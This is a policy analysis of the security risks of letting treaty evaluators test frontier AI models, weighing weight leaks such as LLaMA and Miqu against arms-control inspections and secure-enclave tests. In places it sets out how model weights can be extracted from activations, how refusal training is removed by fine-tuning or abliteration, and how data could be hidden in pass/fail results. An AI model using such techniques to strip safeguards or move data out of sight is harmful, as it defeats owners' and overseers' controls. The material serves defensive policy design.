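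Rounding the outputs or adding noise disrupted the attack, but it worked nearly as well as before once the researchers made larger changes to the input. The number of queries grows with the square of the model's width, so the same measurement in a model 4,096 wide would take about 34 million queries per block, which is probably too many for an evaluator to send unnoticed.

Reading activations on both sides of a linear step would be much more efficient. With the last layer, the copyist sees only the outputs of W and has to guess the hidden states, which is why G remains unknown. An evaluator that can also read the hidden states can solve for W. Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear steps like this one. For a step with 4,096 inputs, slightly more than 4,096 recorded input-output pairs would be enough to calculate the weights almost exactly. An evaluator that could export unlimited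 activations from every step could therefore rebuild nearly the whole model.

The owner can prevent this by limiting how much numerical data leaves its servers, because exact recovery takes at least as many numbers as there are weights. At two bytes per weight, the 7 billion weights of a small model fill about 14 gigabytes, and the last layer of LLaMA 7B fills about 260 megabytes. The evaluator can run its analysis on the owner's computers and take away only the results. For example, one score per prompt for whether the model recognised that it was being tested would take up less than a megabyte for a hundred thousand prompts.

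## Handing over the weights: leaks and open releases

Every limit discussed so far, such as capping queries or withholding log-probabilities and reasoning traces, depends on requests passing through the owner's servers. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can generate as much text as its processors allow, with the full reasoning and logits, and train a student model on all of it. It can also fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies that the owner cannot recall. Giving an evaluator the weights is therefore proliferation, whatever the evaluator intends to do with them.

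Someone who has a model's weights needs little else to use it, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American research organisation RAND. They need processors to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers are arranged), which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, generating 4.3 billion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's set of 800,000 examples, would cost about $21,500. Newer models may cost more to run, but training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

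### How quickly a copy can leave

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer the file in a little over 13 minutes. The transfer takes about 27 minutes at two bytes per weight and less than 7 minutes at four bits per weight.

The cyber tests described earlier might produce between 52 million and 222 million tokens of text. At about four bytes per token, that is less than a gigabyte, or under a thousandth of the size of the weights. An owner that runs the tests on its own servers can therefore protect the weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At 10 kilobytes per second, or about 2,500 tokens per second, even the larger amount of text would take about a day to transfer, while the weights would take more than three years.

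Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use. The limits are probably easier to apply to an evaluation than to a commercial service, because an evaluation has one known user and a predictable amount of output. But they don't help an owner that has agreed to hand over the weights.

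### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The closest parallel to giving an evaluator a copy is Meta's limited release of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta considered applications case by case from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. The models' licence allowed only non-commercial use. Meta said it shared models with researchers to help it "evaluate and improve" them, which is close to what a treaty evaluator would do.

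Within days, a user of the message board 4chan had posted a link to the full LLaMA model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Other users soon said they were running it on their own machines. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. But BitTorrent had no central server to shut down, and Meta could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

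In a letter to Meta's chief executive that June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or on its own computers instead (US Senate, 2023). Their examples of what people had done with LLaMA were fairly minor. Some had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. Stanford had built its Alpaca chatbot on LLaMA and soon took it offline, partly because it gave false answers. The senators expected fraud and other crime to follow, but acknowledged that the full extent of the abuse remained to be seen. The leak is therefore good evidence of how easily an owner can lose control of a model, but not of how much harm follows.

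LLaMA also had few safeguards to remove. The senators reported that when asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and in need of money, LLaMA complied but ChatGPT refused. A treaty evaluator might receive a similar model, because even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues define includes versions without training to refuse harmful requests. If the owner handed over the weights of such a version, there would be no refusal training to remove.

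A public leak is less likely under a treaty than it was with Meta's release, because a treaty has a single recipient. Any of the researchers Meta approved could have leaked LLaMA and hoped to remain anonymous, but a government with the only outside copy would be the obvious suspect. It would also have good reason to keep a valuable model to itself. However, it could use the model without the owner ever finding out.

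### Miqu and the problem of employees

A government that wanted to keep its copy of the weights secret could still lose it through one employee. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that the model was his company's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

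Mistral had taken two precautions that an owner might also consider for an evaluator's copy. It had watermarked the model, which can help an owner trace a leaked copy to the recipient, though this evidently didn't deter the employee. It had also quantised the copy, storing each weight with fewer bits. Quantisation usually reduces a model's accuracy somewhat, but this copy still performed very well. In users' first tests it mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, according to The Decoder, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Within days, another user converted the weights back to a format with more bits per weight, which makes a model easier to fine-tune.

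Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the person who posted the files "might consider attribution", but did not ask for their removal. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it released many of its models openly anyway and regarded this one as old. The owner of a model that can break into hardened networks would have to treat a leak more seriously.

Governments have lost dangerous tools in a similar way. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the NSA. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware attack used one of them and, by RAND's figures, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. An owner therefore has to trust a foreign government's security as well as its intentions.

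### Adapting open models and removing their safeguards

Deliberate releases provide more evidence of what someone who holds a model's weights can do. For example, Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and brought it to market within months of Kimi K2.5's release.

People also routinely remove the safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Many are probably variants of the same few originals, so the number shows how common the practice is rather than how many dangerous models exist.

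A model's owner usually guards against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running filters on its inputs and outputs. The filters are separate software, so somebody who runs the weights on their own computers can leave them out. The refusal behavior is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. So can abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusals.

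Removing a model's safeguards takes little time or money. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that sells access to models with their safeguards permanently removed. Independent testers reportedly found that its service could remove the safeguards from major models in under 10 minutes. That figure comes from a short news item and excludes the time spent developing the tool. But it is plausible, because other changes to a model's behaviour, such as those in the s1 and Alpaca experiments, also cost little. Developers teach a model to refuse late in training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge, so removing the refusals can leave that knowledge largely intact.

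An owner therefore gains almost nothing by training an evaluator's copy of the model to refuse requests. If the evaluator has the weights, the owner should assume that the evaluator's government can use all of the model's capabilities.

### Security levels for weights

Owners who refuse to hand over their weights still have to protect them from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to attack, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

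| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storing weights only on servers; tracking all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protecting weights while the model runs; four independent layers of security |
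| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

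The leading American companies appear to be around SL3. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed the description and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in a risk report that August, Anthropic had put attacks by states using chains of previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer could yet meet that standard.

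Outsiders with permission to use a model are a weak point too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Anthropic could still shut the group out, which it could not have done if the contractor had held the weights.

An evaluator's copy would also give thieves a second place to steal the model from. RAND warns that one less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence. An owner could spend years reaching SL4, and a third country could still take the weights from the evaluator's building. The owner could also do little to stop the evaluator's own government from taking them, since it controls the police and intelligence services there.

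The weak security of American companies is a strong argument for handing over the weights only when theft is nearly certain. The owner has less to lose by sharing weights that a rival state might steal anyway, but an attack can fail, and the owner may discover it in time. If a rival has a 30 per cent chance of stealing a particular model, handing over the weights raises the chance that it has them to 100 per cent, and the owner gives up most of its protection. Even when theft is nearly certain, the owner would do better to improve its security, particularly as an evaluator can run nearly all the same tests without a copy.

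### What the holder still lacks

A leading developer has both model weights and the know-how that went into building the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, distinguishes between the two. Weights give the holder an ability it can use immediately, while know-how, such as a better training method, can improve every later model the holder builds. For example, someone who had learned how to train models on human preferences before researchers published the method would not have had a working chatbot, but could have made all their own future models more useful.

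By this reasoning, a state that receives one set of weights does not become a leading developer. It still lacks the training data, the code and the staff who know which experiments failed. It can learn some of the original developer's methods by studying the weights, but probably not how that developer chose its data or scheduled its training. When the original developer releases a better model a few months later, the state may not be able to match it.

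A shortage of chips would also limit what the state could do. Serving a large model to millions of customers takes huge numbers of chips, which many states don't have, so a rival company that obtained the weights might struggle to compete commercially with the owner.

Dangerous uses need far less computing. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and a few more can hold the text the model is working on, which would be enough to run the model for a small team. AISI's attempts at its harder cyber tasks cost about $10 each on average. Any major government can obtain enough computing to use the model to attack foreign networks or generate training data for its own models.

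Whoever holds the weights may also be able to use the model to make up for some of what they lack. A model that writes good code and designs experiments can help their staff build the next one. So the difference between having a model and being able to build one is less reassuring for a leading model than it was for LLaMA.

### How quickly a copy loses its value

Nobody seems to have directly measured how fast stolen weights lose value, but several indirect measures suggest that it happens within months or a few years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, if a developer spent $100 million on computing for a model, another developer with up-to-date methods could match it for about $50 million eight months later and $12.5 million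 after two years, assuming the price of computing stayed the same. A two-year-old copy would therefore save its holder only an eighth of the original cost, though it would save more for a state that lacked the newer methods.

In AISI's cyber tests, the best Chinese open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months. In cyber capability, a copy of a newly released closed model therefore puts a state perhaps half a year ahead of what anyone can download. The advantage lasts longer if the owner hands over the weights before release.

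The leaked models also became outdated quickly. In July 2023, about five months after announcing LLaMA, Meta openly released a better model, Llama 2, and most developers no longer had a reason to use the leaked weights. Mistral built Miqu by further training Llama 2 and finished the main part of that training in September 2023. Mensch was calling Miqu old by the following January, although it still outperformed most open models.

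A copy can also become more capable over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods applied after a model's main training can greatly improve it at low cost, as happened with the s1 student. A holder could apply new techniques as researchers published them. An evaluation that found no dangerous ability at the handover would therefore be weak evidence of what the same weights could do two years later. By then, the owner could not retrain the copy or add a filter.

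### Dangers that outlast the lead

These measures show how quickly a copy loses its competitive value, but the harm it can do doesn't depend on whether a better model exists. If a model can guide an unskilled person through making a dangerous pathogen, it will still be able to do so after its owner has released three successors. People will be just as vulnerable to the pathogen unless somebody has developed a vaccine or another defence.

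Cyberattacks are a harder case, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older model would exploit. An attacker with a two-year-old model might fail against a well-run company, but many organisations fix known flaws slowly or not at all. RAND gives the example of the SamSam ransomware, which was still succeeding between 2015 and 2018 with flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. It also cites automated scans that found known weaknesses or other security problems in about 40 per cent of websites. An old model could therefore still threaten hospitals and small utilities long after it had stopped threatening banks.

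The best objection is that open models will soon have the same dangerous abilities, after which one more copy makes no difference. That is probably right if developers keep publishing weights as they do now, and an owner who hands over a copy would then give up only a few months of safety. But states that agree to inspect each other's models for dangerous abilities would presumably also want to stop anyone from publishing models that have them. If they succeeded, the evaluator's copy would be one of the few outside the owner's control, and it would stay dangerous for much longer.

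## Weapons inspections that revealed too much

Governments have worried for at least a century that letting a rival inspect their weapons would help the rival as well as reassure it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms.

### Why no level of inspection may be acceptable

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would usually do better to agree on the likely outcome and save the money. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't. A state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect anything it likes, but Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war or an arms race, such as how best to attack a base. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

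Their model has two states, A and B. In each period, A either starts a conflict, which can mean a war or an arms build-up, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to build a new weapon in secret. An attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. B will keep an agreement not to arm only if

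δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the value of the next period relative to the present one. S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. More thorough inspections raise τ and make cheating less attractive.

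A must also prefer the agreement to its alternatives. If A learns too much from the inspections, it may do better by attacking, and B may do better by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The agreement must be worth enough to give each side at least what it could get by abandoning it.

Suppose the disputed goods are worth 1 per period and δ is 0.9, so their total value is 10. A conflict now would leave each side with 4.5 and destroy 1. An attempt to build the weapon costs 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. If it succeeded, a conflict would be worth 9 to B. For the agreement to hold, inspectors who learned only whether B was arming would need to catch at least 74 per cent of failed attempts. The agreement would also collapse if the inspections raised A's payoff in a conflict from 4.5 to more than about 4.7. The table compares three kinds of inspection, assuming that B loses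 whatever A gains.

| Inspections | Failed attempts caught | Value of conflict to A | Value of conflict to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at any time | 95% | 5.0 | 4.0 | No agreement, because A learns too much |
| A few sites | 60% | 4.6 | 4.4 | No agreement, because B would cheat |
| A few sites, with better instruments | 85% | 4.6 | 4.4 | Agreement possible |

If the better instruments don't exist, the two states may have no acceptable option. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

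How bad the trade-off is depends partly on what other secrets are kept near the thing being limited. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, often civilian ones. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they would have to visit many military bases, where they could learn much more.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and nobody needed inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of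 the cupboard". Inspections can therefore threaten a state by exposing its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty show that a better inspection method can rescue an agreement. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either, for fear of exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed continuous monitoring at only one factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its military's objections came more from bureaucracy than from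 real danger, and the two sides reached an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important their cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Comparing the two rounds of INF talks gives better evidence, because the weapons and the two states stayed the same while the inspections and both sides' view of the risk changed.

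### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to eliminate its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), did much of the inspection work. TIME reported in 1999 that UNSCOM had no intelligence section, so it relied on governments for experts, satellite photographs and an American spy plane.

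In 1995 a defector told the CIA that the units hiding Iraq's weapons material also guarded its president, Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM inspectors soon began carrying radio scanners to listen to these units, with the approval of UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus. They sent the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic devices that sent what they picked up to the NSA.

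American officials confirmed all this in a January 1999 Washington Post article, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. They said the United States had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government. They called the extra intelligence a bonus of little value, but other officials conceded to TIME that it could help track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets.

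Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said the United States had stopped sharing what it collected, while American officials said they had cut off only Ritter. UNSCOM could not easily check who was right, because Washington controlled the data. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a second operation, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. This operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The White House would not comment directly on the report, but according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, its spokesman denied that anyone had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam.

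According to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, Ekeus later said the Americans had wanted to know how Iraq's security services were organised, what conventional forces it had and where Saddam was hiding. His account carries some weight because he had often criticised Iraq's treatment of the inspectors, but he did not make clear which incidents had happened while he was in charge.

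These reports cannot have caused Iraq to end its cooperation, because Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October. But Saddam had complained for years that the inspectors were spies. Coe and Vaynman draw on research in captured Iraqi records, including recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. The visits Iraq obstructed were mostly to Saddam's palaces and to the organisation that protected him. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq had none left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

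Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is hard to establish because it assumes that Washington would have settled for permanent inspections with Saddam still in power. Iraq may also have had other reasons for holding back. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, emphasises how hard it was for Iraq's leaders to decide how much to reveal. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that Iraq had a reason to refuse inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide. Similarly, an AI developer's refusal to show its model's internals is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

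The spying reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. According to The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'*, UNSCOM's successor had 270 staff from 44 countries, and only a quarter of them came from UNSCOM. The successor's head, Hans Blix, threatened to dismiss any spies immediately, but admitted that Iraq would not have believed a guarantee.

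Independence from governments also has a drawback. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, warned that inspectors would be less effective if they stopped exchanging information with governments. When inspectors found equipment with both civilian and military uses, for example, they routinely asked the supplying country for details.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

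UNSCOM was looking for weapons that Iraq claimed not to have. Inspectors have a different problem when a state admits to having a warhead and wants credit for dismantling it. They need to confirm that the object in a container is a warhead, but the measurements that would prove it could also reveal how to build one. Plutonium, for instance, gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a full record of them contains clues to the warhead's composition and construction.

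An information barrier is a device that takes measurements without showing them to anyone. A detector records the radiation and passes the data to a computer inside a shielded box. The computer checks a few properties that the two sides have agreed on, such as whether plutonium is present, whether there is less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as in material made for weapons, and whether the mass is above a minimum. A green light comes on if the object passes every check, and a red light comes on if it fails any. The computer then erases the data. The INF factory sensor worked on a similar principle, revealing one fact about a missile while keeping the rest hidden.

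American and Russian laboratories have built prototypes, but it is difficult to make a device that both sides trust. The host worries that the box might secretly store or transmit the measurements, so it wants to examine the box before the inspection and keep it afterwards. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the box to show green whatever is in the container, so they want to do the same. Whichever side last handles the box in private could have tampered with it.

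The two sides can reduce this problem by building several identical boxes and letting the inspectors pick some at random to take home and dismantle. If the host had rigged five of ten boxes and the inspectors took three, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of taking at least one rigged box. But they would still have to recognise the tampering, and a tiny change to a chip is very hard to find. The inspectors can also test a box on harmless objects, but a hidden switch could make it work correctly during tests and give false results later.

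Even if the box works as claimed, a suitable lump of plutonium would pass all three checks without being a warhead. Inspectors could instead compare each object with stored measurements of a warhead, but they would have to be sure that the warhead used for those measurements was genuine.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies more on negotiation than on instruments. Any member can demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another member's facility, and the inspected government can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". The government may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. It may restrict inspectors to rooms they pick at random. If it keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. No government had requested a challenge inspection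 by the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022, so nobody knows how well the rules would work between states that seriously distrusted each other.

An AI agreement could copy the duty to offer an alternative. The fixed questions about reasoning traces described earlier would be one such alternative.

### What AI agreements could monitor from outside

Researchers on AI verification have raised the same concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Coe and Vaynman on the danger that transparency will expose weaknesses an adversary could exploit. Baker and colleagues consider only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. But by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this is the kind of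 access a state is most likely to refuse.

Some limits on AI might be verifiable without any access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways for states to look for forbidden data centres on their own. Satellites can detect their heat and cooling equipment, and customs records can show where chips are going. A state could try to hide a large data centre underground or release its heat into a large body of water, but many of them, like battleships, would be hard to conceal.

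A limit on what models can do is more like a limit on air forces. A satellite can't distinguish a data centre training a medical assistant from one training a model to attack networks. To check what a developer is doing, Wasil and colleagues propose interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. These could reveal the developer's know-how as well as whether it was complying.

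Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban easily, but it would have cost the economy too much. A ban on all large training runs would involve a similar trade-off. States would not need to test each other's models for particular abilities, but they would give up the useful models along with the dangerous ones.

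Publicly released models are an exception, because a state can test them without the owner's cooperation, as AISI did with the Chinese open models described earlier. An agreement limited to released models might therefore need no special access, but it would do little about a dangerous model that its owner used in secret.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

In Iraq, the same people guarded the weapons and the secrets about Saddam's safety, but the two were separate. With an AI model, the ability an evaluator wants to measure is often the one the evaluator's government would like to have. Warhead inspections are a closer comparison, because there too the secret is the design of the object being inspected.

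A state that learns a warhead's design still needs plutonium, factories and years of work to build one, and someone who learns where a missile is can aim at it but not launch it. A developer that has collected enough of a model's answers needs only an open model and some computing power to reproduce part of what it inspected, and one that has the weights needs even less. The risk of copying is not unique to AI, since the INF negotiators also worried about the theft of industrial processes, but copying a model takes unusually little extra work.

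The loss is also harder to reverse in an AI evaluation than in a weapons inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state can take away the other side's advantage by expelling the inspectors. This is plausible for some secrets, since Saddam could change his guards' routines after the inspectors left. But an owner that ends an evaluation cannot take back the answers or weights that the evaluator already has. The trade-off is therefore worse than in Coe and Vaynman's model when an evaluator can carry away a lot of useful material.

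How much a rival gains depends largely on the kind of access, however. The text from the cyber tests described earlier might help a rival with the tested skill but would hardly change the overall balance between two leading states. Handing over the weights would change that balance, at least for some months. A state that refuses to hand over weights could still safely allow a good deal of questioning of the model.

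Remote testing also gives an owner protection that Iraq never had. Inspectors brought scanners into the country in backpacks, and technicians could reportedly hide antennas in cameras that Iraq had agreed to. An evaluator that sends questions to a model on the owner's servers brings no equipment and sees no buildings or staff. The owner can record every question and answer, limit the number, and stop the test at once if the questions change. The owner loses some of this protection if the evaluator brings its own computer onto the premises to read reasoning traces, and would need to inspect that computer as carefully as a host inspects an information barrier.

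These records do not show what the evaluator's government does with the answers, so a promise to use the answers only for evaluation would be very hard to check. The United States defended the extra intelligence it got from Iraq as a by-product of legitimate work, and a government that trained a model on test transcripts could make the same defense.

Remote testing is less reassuring for the evaluator. A visitor to a missile factory can see the missiles, but a remote evaluator has to trust that the owner is running the right model and returning its real answers. Scher and Thiergart list confirming that the correct model is being tested among the main difficulties of evaluating a rival's AI. One solution is to run the test on hardware that both sides trust, but they would then have to check the chips. Baker and colleagues list confirming that a finished chip matches its published design as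 an unsolved research problem.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but it depended on one government for much of its equipment and expertise. An international AI evaluator could easily end up in the same position, because many of the people and chips it would need are in the United States and China. The evaluator could reduce this risk by using staff from many countries, as UNSCOM's successor did, and by testing models on the owner's servers so that it never held a copy that either government could steal.

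## Evaluations that return only scores

A computer could do the job of a neutral inspector. The owner would load its model, the evaluator would load its tests, and the computer would release only the results both sides had agreed to release, much as an information barrier shows a coloured light instead of radiation data. Neither side would see the other's material, and nobody would read the model's answers. The evaluator would have no text to train a rival model on, so the owner would have much less reason to cap queries or alter outputs.

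### How a sealed test works

Most designs use a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected mode of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the people running the data centre cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against certificates the manufacturer publishes.

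Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues describe the procedure in similar terms. A complete test would go roughly as follows:

1. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test, including the rule for what it may output.
2. Each side checks the chip's signed fingerprint to confirm that the enclave is running that program. It then sends in its model or tests, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
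3. The enclave computes a fingerprint of the model's weights and code.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers inside the enclave.
5. The enclave signs the results together with the model's fingerprint, releases both and erases everything else.

The fingerprint helps the evaluator check that the owner has not substituted a weaker model. If the owner also runs its deployed model in an enclave, that model's fingerprint should match the tested model's. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. To link the model to a declared training run, inspectors could repeat parts of the run and compare the resulting weights. A matching fingerprint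 doesn't rule out a better model that the owner has never declared.

Approving the program is harder when its code contains secrets, as a developer's software for running its model often does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side hide parts of its code. Software would check that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

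### How much the results can carry

A pass-or-fail result has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. A thousand such results carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The text from the cyber tests described earlier might fill 200 to 900 megabytes, which is more than a million times as much.

This limit holds even if the evaluator is dishonest. An evaluator could write a test whose passes and failures encoded some of the model's text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so a test with 1,000 pass/fail results could encode about 60 tokens. One reasoning trace of R1's average length would take about 100 such tests, and a training set of 1,000 traces about 100,000. Compressing the text first might reduce these numbers several-fold, but the method would still be impractical. Copying a small model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each,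 would take 112 million tests. Baker and colleagues add that the approved program could let the evaluator's tests run the model without letting them read individual weights.

Individual results could still have one use in training. A dishonest evaluator could ask the model which of two answers from the evaluator's student model was better, and collect 1,000 judgments per test. DeepSeek trained its grading model on 66,000 compared pairs, so the evaluator would need at least 66 tests to collect as many. The owner can prevent this by releasing only the total. A total out of 1,000 carries less than 10 bits and doesn't show which answers the model preferred. If the agreement sets a limit on some ability, the enclave could release a single bit showing whether the model exceeded it.

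The calculation covers only the output the two sides intended. Error messages or the time a test takes could also carry information. If an evaluator could distinguish 1,000 different finishing times, they would add about 10 bits. The program can avoid this by releasing every result at a fixed time in a fixed format.

### What a rival learns from a score

Rivals can still learn from a score what is possible. If a developer learns that a competitor's model can break into a hardened network unaided, it can invest in the same ability with more confidence of success. It could also use scores for separate skills to decide where to concentrate. AISI already publishes detailed results of this kind for American models, so a treaty evaluation would give rivals the most new information when the model was still secret.

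Scores could also affect how fast the two sides develop AI. Scher and Thiergart hope that evaluations would slow a race by showing each side that the other was keeping its promise to move slowly. But a score that showed one side far ahead could speed the race up, and a very low score would expose a weakness that the model's owner might prefer to hide. Releasing only whether a model had exceeded the agreed limit would reduce both problems.

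### Three pilots

The first trial between two organisations involved AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which tested GPT-2, an old public model used in place of Anthropic's own, on five entries from a biology dataset. The process took about 28 minutes. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the two organisations spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

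*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that releases a single combined result for each test. The prototype ran an open Llama model with 8 billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent on an ordinary graphics processor. The score was lower partly because the model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave. A treaty evaluator should be wary of testing a compressed copy, since the full model may have abilities that the copy lacks.

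Their enclave did not support graphics processors, so computation inside it was very slow and expensive. Running 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave. Without it, the same run cost $2.61 on a general-purpose processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Newer hardware has removed most of this cost. Nvidia's H100 supports enclaves directly, and using one slows computation by less than 5 per cent.

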